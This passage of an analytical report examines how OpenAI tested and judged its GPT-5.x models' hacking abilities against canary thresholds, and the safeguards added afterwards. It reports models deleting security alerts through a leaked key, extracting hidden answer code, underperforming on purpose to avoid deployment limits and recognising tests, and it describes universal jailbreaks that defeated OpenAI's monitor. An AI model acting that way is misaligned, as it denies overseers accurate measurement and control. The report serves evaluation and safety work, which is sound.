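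OpenAI also treats two kinds of missing answer in opposite ways. It counts refusals as successes, which guards against missing a dangerous capability. But it did not fully test GPT-5.2 Thinking on four range scenarios, and it counted those as failures because its testing suggested that the model was unlikely to pass them. If the model had passed all four, its score would have been 73 percent instead of 47.

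### How much of a score is chance

Each model attempts CVE-Bench's 34 tasks three times, for a total of 102 attempts. GPT-5.2-Codex's score of 87 percent therefore corresponds to 89 successes and GPT-5.3-Codex's 90 percent to 92, a difference of three attempts.

If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 79 to 92 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex and from about 83 to 95 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. Two models of equal ability would differ by three or more successes in over half of such comparisons. OpenAI would need nearly 1,800 attempts per model, or more than 50 runs of the whole set, to reliably distinguish a true success rate of 87 percent from one of 90 percent.

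Chance matters most when a model is close to the pass mark. Suppose the mark is 90 successes out of 102. A model with a true success rate of 87 percent would reach it by luck about 45 percent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 90 percent would fall short about 20 percent of the time.

The problem is larger for the Cyber Range, which has only 15 scenarios. Twelve passes out of 15 give an interval of roughly 55 to 93 percent. One scenario is worth nearly 7 points, which is the entire difference between the scores of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. If both models had a 5 percent chance of passing that scenario on each attempt, they would still get different verdicts on it about half the time.

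These calculations rest on assumptions that don't fully hold. CVE-Bench tasks vary in difficulty, and a model probably solves some of them every time, so rerunning the same 34 tasks would produce less variation than the intervals suggest. But for estimating how the model would do on other web flaws of the same kind, three attempts at one task provide less information than single attempts at three different tasks, so the intervals understate the uncertainty. The interval for the range is also unreliable, because it is calculated as if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, when OpenAI's staff designed them by hand.

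With few runs, even a large difference between models' success rates can be due to chance. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that UK AISI ran two models on a simulated corporate attack with 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 runs and Anthropic's Mythos in 3 of 10, a success rate 50 percent higher. But if both models had a true success rate of 25 percent, their results would still differ by at least one run about 80 percent of the time. The results do show that both models can complete the attack, which may be all a canary needs to detect.

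Scores can also vary between tests for reasons other than chance. Irregular tested GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025 and again for the February report on its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.2-Codex's average success rate fell from 79 to 68 percent on network attacks, and from 80 to 75 percent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Irregular ran only its medium and hard challenges in December, and the selection of challenges and the supporting software may have differed in February. Both drops were larger than the 3-point gap between the two models on CVE-Bench.

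A developer that wants to rule out a capability should therefore require the top of the confidence interval, not just the score, to be below the pass mark. This causes more false alarms, but it stops a developer from clearing a model because of an unlucky run. GPT-5.2-Codex would have failed this requirement because its interval on CVE-Bench extends to 92 percent, above the 90 percent that OpenAI counted as a pass for the model's successor.

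### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's reports on the four models it released between November 2025 and March 2026 give no numerical pass mark for any of the three cybersecurity tests in their text or tables. The reports also show scores in charts, but if any chart marks a threshold, the text doesn't mention it. In November, OpenAI wrote that it compared CTF scores with thresholds established by the Preparedness Framework, but the framework defines High capability in words, which someone still has to translate into a percentage.

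OpenAI's verdicts narrow down the possible numbers, provided that the pass marks stayed the same.

| Test | Result that fell short | Result that passed | Implied pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional CTFs | 76% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) | GPT-5.3-Codex, with no figure in the text | Above 76% |
| CVE-Bench | 87% (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 90% (GPT-5.3-Codex) | Above 87% and at most 90% |
| Cyber Range | None named | 73% (GPT-5.4) | At most 73% |

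The CTF estimate also assumes that the 76 percent OpenAI announced in December refers to the professional challenges. GPT-5.2-Codex probably passed that test, because GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its score.

The estimate for CVE-Bench is very narrow, and GPT-5.4's result casts doubt on it. OpenAI stated that GPT-5.4 met every canary threshold but did worse on CVE-Bench than GPT-5.3-Codex. In the text, OpenAI gives no score for GPT-5.4 and says only that it did better than GPT-5.2 Thinking. For one pass mark to fit all three verdicts, GPT-5.4 must have scored above 87 percent and below 90, which means it succeeded in 90 or 91 of 102 attempts.

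That is possible, but if GPT-5.4 scored 87 percent or less, OpenAI must have lowered the mark or relied on something besides the average. It might have looked at the pattern of mistakes, for example, since its stated objection to GPT-5.2-Codex was a lack of sustained consistency. OpenAI also noted that GPT-5.4's results closely matched those of GPT-5.3-Codex, so it may have used the earlier model as a reference and paid less attention to the exact mark.

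Either way, little published evidence supports the most consequential verdict. On the test that OpenAI chose to measure consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex had three fewer successes than the model that passed. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had other evidence and may have had good reasons for its decision, but nobody outside the company can tell from these scores whether the February crossing reflected a real change in the model or ordinary variation between runs.

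Publishing the marks would help to settle this. A canary threshold is supposed to be fixed in advance, and outsiders can check that only if the developer publishes the number and the scoring rule before the results. OpenAI already publishes a mark for TroubleshootingBench and doesn't appear to have suffered for it, though a developer may worry that outsiders will quibble over a point or two when the final decision rests on judgement anyway. OpenAI kept all three tests in its report on GPT-5.5, so the marks still matter.

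### Leaving time to respond

A mark set exactly at the danger point gives its warning too late, because models improve between tests and developers need time to build safeguards. The mark has to be lower by the amount of progress expected in both periods, plus an allowance for noise:

pass mark = danger point − pace × (time until the next test + time to build safeguards) − allowance for noise.

Scores can rise so fast that the pass mark falls close to zero or below it. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that CTF scores rose from 27 to 76 percent in three months, or about 16 points a month. Suppose OpenAI tests a new model every six weeks and needs three and a half months to build safeguards. The pass mark would then have to be five months of progress below the danger point, which at that pace is about 82 points. With a danger point of 90 percent,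 the pass mark would be 8 percent, and with a danger point below 82 percent it would be negative.

Subtracting points in this way exaggerates the problem somewhat, because scores can't keep rising at the same rate as they approach 100 percent. A better method is to track the odds of success, which roughly doubled each month, from about 0.4 to 1 in August to about 3 to 1 in November. At that pace, the odds would multiply by 36 in five months. If the danger point is 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1, dividing those odds by 36 gives a pass mark of about 20 percent. GPT-5 had already scored 27 percent in August, so by either method it should have set off the alarm before OpenAI released it.

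Two scores are a poor basis for a trend, though. OpenAI attributed much of the jump to the model's ability to condense its earlier work, and a developer can introduce a technique like that only once. The CTF score didn't rise between December and February. When progress comes in jumps, a fixed margin will be far too wide in some months and too narrow in others.

Expert forecasts may not solve this problem either. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it estimated that other companies would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities, Axios reported. UK AISI's results for GPT-5.5 soon put that estimate in doubt.

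Anthropic earlier tried to define a margin by training resources instead of test scores. Under its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), since rewritten, it planned to make its tests trigger early, with a "safety buffer" equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It would test its models after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months to catch improvements from other sources. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test could therefore increase fourfold in effective compute before the next and still be short of the danger point by a factor of 1.5. This explicitly linked the margin to the testing schedule. But Anthropic still had to estimate how much more dangerous a sixfold increase would make a model, and the buffer gave less protection against gains from better tools, which need no extra training.

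Companies that sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps them comply with the EU's AI Act, commit to running lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at "trigger points" that they define and justify beforehand. These might be dates, amounts of training compute or stages of development. A trigger point determines when to run a test, whereas a canary threshold determines which result counts as a warning. When these companies decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin for improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that might not work. The Code sets no numerical margin, so each company has to estimate the pace of progress itself.

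OpenAI's timetable suggests a more practical solution, which is to decide when to start building safeguards separately from when to switch them on. On December 18, 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex was below High, and seven weeks later it released GPT-5.3-Codex as High. Its cyber safeguards took months to build, so it must have started before any model crossed all three thresholds. A developer could formalise what OpenAI did in effect by setting a low pass mark for starting the work and a higher one for switching the safeguards on. It could accept many false alarms at the low mark, because acting on them would take staff time without restricting any users.

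At the High level, a developer that gets the margin wrong can still delay release until safeguards are ready. At the Critical level, delaying release isn't enough, because the model may already be dangerous when its test results arrive. Astra, for example, was still in development when OpenAI issued its first warning. A canary for the Critical level needs a wide margin, and its tests must be hard enough that a score well below the danger point still exceeds the scores of today's models.

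## Running the tests so that a low score counts as evidence

A score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, so even a well-chosen canary threshold gives no warning if poor test conditions keep a capable model's score below it. A score above the threshold still counts as evidence of the capability under poor conditions, because better conditions would only have raised it. But a developer who wants to rule out a capability needs good conditions, because a low score could come from a weak model or a weak set-up.

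OpenAI's framework calls for tests that approximate the most an attacker could get out of a model. Testers should use the most capable settings, the best supporting software available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If the company plans to publish the model's weights, testers should also try training it further, as attackers could. Even these tests can understate a model's capabilities, because people keep finding better techniques afterward. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.4 lists longer runs, further training and different supporting software among the changes that might bring out more capability than its tests did.

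### Tools and harness

A language model produces only text, so it needs a harness to act on a computer. The harness is software that passes the model's commands to the machine, returns the results, and condenses the record of the model's work when it grows too long. A capable model can fail because of a bad harness.

The harness can also make models harder to compare. In its evaluation of GPT-5.3-Codex, Irregular ran the new model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line programming tool, but ran the two older models in an agent Irregular had built.

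| | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Codex CLI | Irregular's agent | Irregular's agent |
| Network attacks | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

Both the model and the harness changed between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, so either could account for the 18-point gain on network attacks. The two older models used the same harness, so it can't by itself explain the 32-point gap between them. OpenAI builds its Codex models for its own programming tools, so GPT-5.2-Codex may have performed poorly with an unfamiliar agent, but this is a guess.

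Running all three models in both harnesses would separate the two effects. Testers should then compare models using results from the same harness. They should use each model's best result to rule out a capability, since an attacker can use whichever harness works.

In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes stopped before solving a challenge, often because it gave up or asked for hints against its instructions. According to OpenAI's account, Irregular then made it continue. Testers who recorded those runs as failures would have underestimated the model, because any attacker can tell a model to keep going.

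### Attempts and reasoning effort

*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of emulated networks for testing AI attackers, found that current systems' results on long exercises vary a great deal from one run to the next. If Anthropic's Mythos Preview completes UK AISI's simulated corporate attack 30 percent of the time, as its 3 successes in 10 suggest, a single attempt will fail 70 percent of the time, and three attempts will all fail 34 percent of the time. With ten attempts, the chance of no successes falls to about 3 percent.

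Developers also choose how much a model reasons before each step. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) no longer reports a single score but shows how performance changes with reasoning effort. This helps readers judge whether a low score rules out a dangerous capability, because if performance is still rising at the highest setting, the model may be capable of more. However, a high setting doesn't make up for a short run, and a model that reasons longer at every step may use up its allowance sooner.

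Some failures have trivial causes, such as a broken tool, that no setting will fix. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that finding the limit of what models can do requires giving them the resources to get past such obstacles. Staff can't do this by hand for hundreds of tasks, so a developer about to rule out a capability could pick the handful of failures that matter most and have someone watch those runs.

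### How long the model may work

Testers usually stop a run after a fixed number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. This limit used to matter little, because most models soon got stuck and further tokens only added cost. That changed with the models of late 2025, according to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with Irregular. When the institute raised its limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, models solved about 8 percent of its tasks for the first time. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

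AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. If each fivefold increase in tokens added the same 12.5 points, the model would score 17.5 percent with 10 million. With an alarm threshold of 25 percent, testers would clear the model if they stopped at 10 million tokens but raise the alarm if they continued to 50 million.

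Long exercises are even more sensitive to the token budget. UK AISI's 32-step corporate attack, called "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that with up to 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit. No model finished the whole attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, so every model would have appeared incapable of it in a test capped at 10 million.

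A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because the tokens a model needs rise with the time a skilled person would take. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. This trend is based only on cyber and software tasks, and there is a lot of variation around it. The longest tasks are also the ones that most resemble the sustained campaigns OpenAI worries about. If the trend holds, no model could complete a week-long operation within 50 million tokens, however skilled it was.

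A low token limit also makes progress look slower. AISI estimated the longest cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that the best models complete 80 percent of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, the trend in this measure was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. A developer that judges the pace of progress from low-budget runs will therefore set its pass mark with too little margin.

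The most direct way to tell whether a run was long enough is to check whether the score had stopped rising. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) treated a curve as flat if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, none of the ten models' curves had flattened by 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, two of five had flattened by 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5's flattened at a low level, and that of a newer version of Mythos Preview flattened after the model had completed most of the steps. Only a curve that flattens at a low level, like Sonnet 4.5's, supports ruling a capability out. Even then, McFadyen and colleagues caution that the test's own rules, such as a cap on the number of turns or poor handling of a long record, may have caused the plateau.

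More tokens don't help with everything. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All of them kept improving, but each tenfold increase helped no more than the one before, and eventually helped less. A developer who extrapolates in a straight line may therefore overestimate the gains from extreme budgets.

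A low score at a fixed budget therefore rules out danger only from attackers who spend no more than the testers did. This is weak assurance because the testers spent little. Runs of up to 50 million tokens cost UK AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, which is too little to justify a large company stopping its runs early. AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to track trends, which is sensible because a common limit keeps models comparable, but that limit is a poor choice for judging whether a model is safe.

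OpenAI's February report gives the number of attempts for each of its three cyber tests but no token or time limit, so readers can't tell how many of the earlier models' failures on the Cyber Range came from running out of tokens or time.

A model can also fail a long exercise because of an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested. Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower", a range that tests attacks on industrial control systems, but AISI pointed out that it had got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first. Starting the model past that network would test whether it can attack the control systems. Hints can also get a model past an obstacle. OpenAI found that earlier models could complete one new range scenario only when testers supplied certain technical details.

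### Web access

Attackers can search the web, so a test without web access may understate how much a model would help them. OpenAI designed its "Firewall Evasion" scenario for a model with web access, because the intended route depends on a vulnerability from 2025, but then ran it without access. GPT-5.3-Codex found the flaw anyway by probing the target, while GPT-5.2-Codex failed. The older model's failure shows that it couldn't rediscover the flaw, which is harder than looking it up.

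The sensible rule is to allow browsing on private exercises and block it on public ones, where a model could look up the solution. Irregular allowed browsing on its private challenges, and OpenAI had little reason to block it on a range it had built itself.

### Refusals

A model that refuses to attack a system gets the same zero as one that doesn't know how. OpenAI says in the biology chapter of its February report that it counts refusals as successes. The wording is general enough to cover cybersecurity, but the cybersecurity chapter doesn't repeat the rule or give any refusal rates. OpenAI did write that refusals were below 4 percent on "all of our other evals", but that may mean only the other biology tests.

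The rule of counting refusals as successes suits single questions much better than long exercises. A model passes a Cyber Range scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 runs, so under this rule a model with no hacking skill would pass about 48 percent of the scenarios if 4 percent of its runs ended in a refusal. Counting refusals as failures can understate a model's skill, because a model that refuses halfway through an attack might have been able to finish it.

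It is better to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, as OpenAI's framework recommends. OpenAI gave METR access to both the finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, and what METR (2026) calls a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual refusals. The February report doesn't specify which version of GPT-5.3-Codex OpenAI used in its own cyber tests. The choice could have affected the scores, because OpenAI had trained the model to refuse unauthorised destructive actions against other people's systems. In March, OpenAI published one set of biology results with refusals counted as successes and without. Doing the same for the cyber tests would at least show readers how much counting refusals as successes changed the scores.

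### Unintended solutions

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex found unplanned routes to the goal in two cyber range scenarios, both times through a logging service that was part of the test infrastructure and exposed secrets.

In "EDR Evasion", the model was supposed to avoid setting off alarms. It set off too many, then found a key in a log, used it to get into the system that stored the alerts, deleted them and retrieved the flag. After OpenAI closed this gap, the model tried similar tricks without success, and OpenAI recorded a failure. In "HTTPS Oracle", the model was supposed to exploit faulty encryption but found the password in the logging traffic. After OpenAI closed that gap, the model found the intended flaw and passed.

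There is a good case for counting such successes. Real networks often contain secrets left in logs, and real attackers don't care which route the defenders expected. OpenAI called the model's behaviour "realistic but unintended tradecraft". Deleting the alerts arguably took more initiative than avoiding them. Counting EDR Evasion as a pass would have raised the model's score on the range from 80 to 87 percent.

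The argument against this is that the score would partly measure the testers' mistakes. A company's network wouldn't contain this logging service, and a model that gets in through it hasn't shown the skill the scenario was written to test. Two models would also face different tests if only one happened to find the gap.

OpenAI's practice of closing the gap and running the scenario again is right for measuring the intended skill, and the two reruns gave different results. But the first result should stay in the evidence. When the aim is to rule out a capability, a success should count unless it depended on something an attacker would never meet outside the test. A success that relied on a password left in a log would count, but one that relied on a copy of the answer in the scoring program would not.

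METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows how much can depend on the scoring. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

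| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR didn't consider any of the three robust. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research, but the time horizon alone couldn't have shown this. METR relied on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in capabilities.

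METR's usual method makes sense for its own tasks, because reading a hidden answer doesn't show that a model can write software. Cheating is harder to define in a hacking test, where the skill being tested is getting into places that are supposed to be closed. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so testers should report the prompt along with the rest of the set-up.

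### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looked for this in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. OpenAI reported that Apollo found GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on knowledge questions even when nothing in the prompt gave it a reason to, and that in some cases its reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.4 underperformed only when Apollo gave it an explicit goal that a low score would serve, and that its accuracy then fell by 6 percentage points.

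Apollo also found signs of test awareness in 21.3 percent of the GPT-5.4 reasoning it examined, more than in earlier models. GPT-5.4 often recognised the test and decided not to manipulate its score, but awareness still makes the results harder to trust, because a model that can tell a test from real use could behave differently in each. METR also observed substantial test awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol.

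None of these findings shows that a model held back on a hacking exercise. A 6-point drop would not change the result for a model far below a pass mark, but GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on CVE-Bench with a score only 3 points below its successor's. OpenAI's framework calls for developers to respond to sandbagging by either finding a test method that overcomes it or using a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored without it. If that estimate added 6 points, a developer could not rule out a capability in a model that missed the mark by 3.

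### A checklist for low scores

The questions below apply to any report that uses a low score to rule out a capability. The last column gives the answers for the three cyber tests in OpenAI's February report. That report also included results for earlier models that OpenAI had placed below High.

| Question | Answer that supports ruling out | OpenAI's cyber tests |
|---|---|---|
| Had the score stopped rising when the runs ended? | Yes, at a low level | No token or time limit given |
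| Did the model get enough attempts? | Yes, enough to reveal rare successes | 16 per hacking puzzle and range scenario, 3 per CVE-Bench task |
| Did it have a good harness and the highest reasoning effort? | Yes, and testers tried alternatives | Common hacking tools; effort not stated |
| Could it use the web? | Yes, unless solutions are public | Not in Firewall Evasion |
| What happened to refusals? | Testers used a version that rarely refuses | No rule or rates in the cybersecurity chapter |
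| What happened to unintended solutions? | Testers reported results before and after repairs | Described, repaired and rerun |
| Did anyone look for deliberate underperformance? | Yes, on similar tasks | Yes, but on knowledge questions |

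## Interpreting and acting on a crossed threshold: the case of GPT-5.3-Codex

A model that crosses a canary threshold has clearly done what the tests required, but the developer still has to decide what that implies about attacks the tests don't include. OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-5.3-Codex had six steps, one of them unstated, and some are much better supported than others.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
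| A High model would do well on all three tests | Weak; it rests on a study of past incidents that OpenAI hasn't published |
| Doing well on all three doesn't make a model High | Strong |
| Every earlier model fell short on at least one test | Thin for GPT-5.2-Codex, which had only three fewer successes on CVE-Bench than its successor |
| GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three | Plausible, but OpenAI hasn't published the pass marks |
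| No other evidence rules out High (unstated) | Fairly strong |
| A model that might be High should be treated as High | A policy choice |

The claim that a High model would do well on all three tests is the weakest, because a model can meet the written definition by either of two routes. OpenAI needed this claim to clear earlier models, since failing a test rules a model out only if every High model would pass it. If the claim is false, OpenAI may have wrongly cleared one of those models. The February decision doesn't depend on the claim, because GPT-5.3-Codex would be no easier to clear if the claim were false. Doubts about the incident study are therefore a stronger reason to worry about the releases of late 2025 than about GPT-5.3-Codex.

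The February decision depends on the unstated step. Passing three imperfect tests leaves the question open only if no other evidence settles it. The exercises that the model still failed and the results of outside testers might have settled it.

### What changed between December and February

The largest change was on the Cyber Range, OpenAI's set of emulated networks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 60 percent of the 15 scenarios, GPT-5.2-Codex 53 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex 80 percent. GPT-5.4 later passed 73 percent.

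GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It passed five that its predecessor had failed, including three that no earlier model had passed, and failed one that its predecessor had passed. One of the three required the model to keep control of a compromised machine over an unreliable connection. OpenAI considered the basic approach fairly simple but hard to execute, because it took long coordination and a lot of trial and error. OpenAI took the result as a sign that the model could recover from setbacks during long tasks.

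GPT-5.3-Codex still failed three scenarios. One required it to evade security software, another to intercept traffic by impersonating trusted parts of a network, and the third to gain higher privileges through insecure internal services. GPT-5.4 failed the same three, plus one that involved changing a network's firewall rules.

Though few, these failures matter because the first way a model can reach OpenAI's High level is by automating operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and the scenario with automated detection is the closest the range comes to one. The model's results show a large improvement on poorly defended networks, but they are weak evidence against the claim that it could automate attacks on well-defended ones. OpenAI wrote that the range results were "consistent with" High capability, which is true, but they are also consistent with a model that falls short of it.

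Scores on the other two tests hardly moved. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional capture-the-flag challenges. On CVE-Bench, the test of flaws in web applications, it scored 90 percent, compared with 87 percent for the older model. OpenAI's own evidence about the second route to High, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, was therefore almost the same as in December, when the company placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High.

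The best new evidence on that route came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to OpenAI, CAISI's experts used GPT-5.3-Codex to find previously unknown bugs in open- and closed-source software. The model was still making progress on difficult tasks after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of work. Real software is a much better test of this skill than puzzles with planted flaws. But OpenAI didn't report the number or severity of the bugs, or whether GPT-5.2-Codex could have found them too.

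GPT-5.4's results make it harder to say what counts as crossing a threshold. OpenAI stated that the model met every canary threshold, but an appendix it added to its report on March 17 gives a CVE-Bench score of 86.27 percent, or 88 successes in 102 attempts. GPT-5.2-Codex had 89 successes, and OpenAI had judged it too inconsistent to rate as High.

| Model | CVE-Bench | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
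| GPT-5.4 mini | 83% | Below High |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | Treated as High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 87% | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 90% | Treated as High |

GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.4, may have fallen short on a different test. For the other three models, no single pass mark on the average score fits all of OpenAI's statements. OpenAI may have rerun the test for the appendix, or it may have treated GPT-5.4 as High mainly because the model was so similar to GPT-5.3-Codex. Relying on similarity would be a reasonable policy, but it wouldn't show that GPT-5.4 crossed a threshold fixed in advance.

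### Irregular's results

Irregular found GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, a much less dramatic conclusion. The table shows average success rates on single tasks and the number of multi-stage challenges solved in CyScenarioBench.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 68% | 86% | 88% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 75% | 72% | 73% |
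| Evading detection | 52% | 53% | 48% |
| CyScenarioBench | None solved | None solved | 5 of 11 solved |

The change of harness may explain the gain on network attacks. The other two rates for GPT-5.3-Codex were within 3 points of its predecessor's.

If Irregular was right that the models were similar, OpenAI's different verdicts on them are hard to defend. Either GPT-5.3-Codex was probably below High, like the earlier models, or OpenAI should probably have rated the earlier models High too. The second possibility is plausible. In December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had cost Irregular an average of $5.90 in usage fees for each successful attempt at a vulnerability challenge. An attacker could afford thousands of attempts at that price, although finding a valuable flaw in real software would usually cost more.

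GPT-5.3-Codex's failure on every CyScenarioBench challenge is the best evidence that it couldn't automate an attack from start to finish, but it doesn't rule out High. The result doesn't address the second route, and it shows only what the model did without a person to help when it lost track of its plan. A model with a small chance of success can also score zero. GPT-5.4, which solved 5 of the 11 challenges a month later, had an average success rate of only 11 percent.

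Irregular's and OpenAI's results also conflict on GPT-5.4. The newer model did better than GPT-5.3-Codex on Irregular's multi-stage challenges but worse on OpenAI's Cyber Range. Both tests are supposed to measure long operations, so a developer relying on only one would get a misleading picture of which model was more dangerous.

### A false alarm, an early warning or neither

A false alarm can still be a useful early warning if a later model soon acquires the capability. A pass mark with a safety margin is set so that models cross it before they acquire the capability.

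For end-to-end automation, the February crossing was probably a false alarm of this early kind. GPT-5.3-Codex failed in the one scenario with automated defences and in all of Irregular's multi-stage challenges. GPT-5.4 then solved nearly half of those challenges, but an 11 percent success rate is far from dependable automation, and OpenAI still wasn't certain that GPT-5.4 was High. GPT-5.4's result shows that the capability was improving but doesn't show that it had arrived by March.

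The evidence doesn't show whether the model meets the criterion for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. CAISI's discoveries suggest a useful ability, but nobody published a comparison of researchers working with and without the model. Because meeting either criterion is enough for High, the overall verdict on the crossing has to be "undecidable" on the evidence available at the time.

OpenAI has since settled a similar case in biology. In August 2025, it treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence, mainly to prepare for stronger versions. In March 2026, it concluded that GPT-5 had not been High. The main evidence was a randomised trial in which novices did virology tasks in a physical laboratory. Among those with access to AI models, 5.2 percent completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet.

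OpenAI called this evidence compelling, but the trial's results are less certain than that. A broader estimate put novices' success rate with the models at about 1.4 times the rate without them, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility that the models more than doubled success. GPT-5 also became available only partway through the trial. Still, the trial measured people attempting the dangerous task with and without help, and cybersecurity lacks this kind of evidence.

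By OpenAI's account, its warning about GPT-5 was a false alarm, and it took about seven months to find out. By then OpenAI had released more capable models, which it continued to treat as High. A developer that waits for this kind of proof about a model will usually have released a more capable one by the time it gets it.

None of this makes the February decision a mistake. If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 5 percent. It would be hard to argue that the chance was lower for a model that had just found unknown bugs in real software. This reasoning holds only if the safeguards prevent a good deal of harm and their drawbacks are tolerable.

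### The safeguards that followed

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse help with clearly harmful actions, such as stealing credentials, and to give limited answers to requests in a grey area. It also used two other models to monitor users' conversations. The first flagged anything related to cybersecurity, and the second checked whether a request or answer was harmful or "high-risk dual use".

Repeated flags could lead to a warning, restricted access or a ban. OpenAI also sent some suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, which it considered less capable in cybersecurity. Professionals who needed the advanced functions could verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Fortune (2026) reported at launch that OpenAI was holding back full access through its API, the interface that lets other software use a model automatically and at scale.

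The monitor made many mistakes on a deliberately difficult set of examples. It caught 89 percent of the risky answers, but only 24 percent of the answers it flagged were risky. It caught 78 percent of users' risky requests, and 37 percent of the requests it flagged were risky. These rates show that OpenAI had chosen to catch more attackers even if that hindered more legitimate users, as it had with the canary thresholds. Because the set was full of borderline cases, the rates don't measure how often the monitor would wrongly flag ordinary users.

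Determined attackers could still get past the monitor. OpenAI's testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that defeat the monitor across a range of requests, and found six complete ones. UK AISI developed another in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, that jailbreak succeeded on about 78 percent of a set of prohibited requests.

OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that new jailbreaks would be hard to find and that account monitoring would still expose people who used them. The monitoring argument has some force, because two hundred attempts at one forbidden request would look suspicious. The claim that jailbreaks would be hard to find is less convincing, because ten hours of expert work is very little for the well-resourced attackers most likely to run a severe campaign.

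Rerouting may also have reduced the danger less than OpenAI intended. On Irregular's single tasks, GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.3-Codex at network attacks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-5.3-Codex did better on OpenAI's Cyber Range, and the difference in harnesses makes Irregular's comparison uncertain. But if Irregular's results were the better guide, OpenAI was moving suspicious users to a model that was just as useful to them for many tasks.

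In March, OpenAI stopped rerouting cyber requests. For GPT-5.4, it instead blocked individual high-risk messages from customers whose data it had agreed not to retain, unless they had joined Trusted Access. For most other users, it relied on monitoring and acted against accounts afterwards. GPT-5.4 was still rated "High", but a wrongly flagged user was less likely to lose access to the model altogether.

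### Legitimate users caught by mistake

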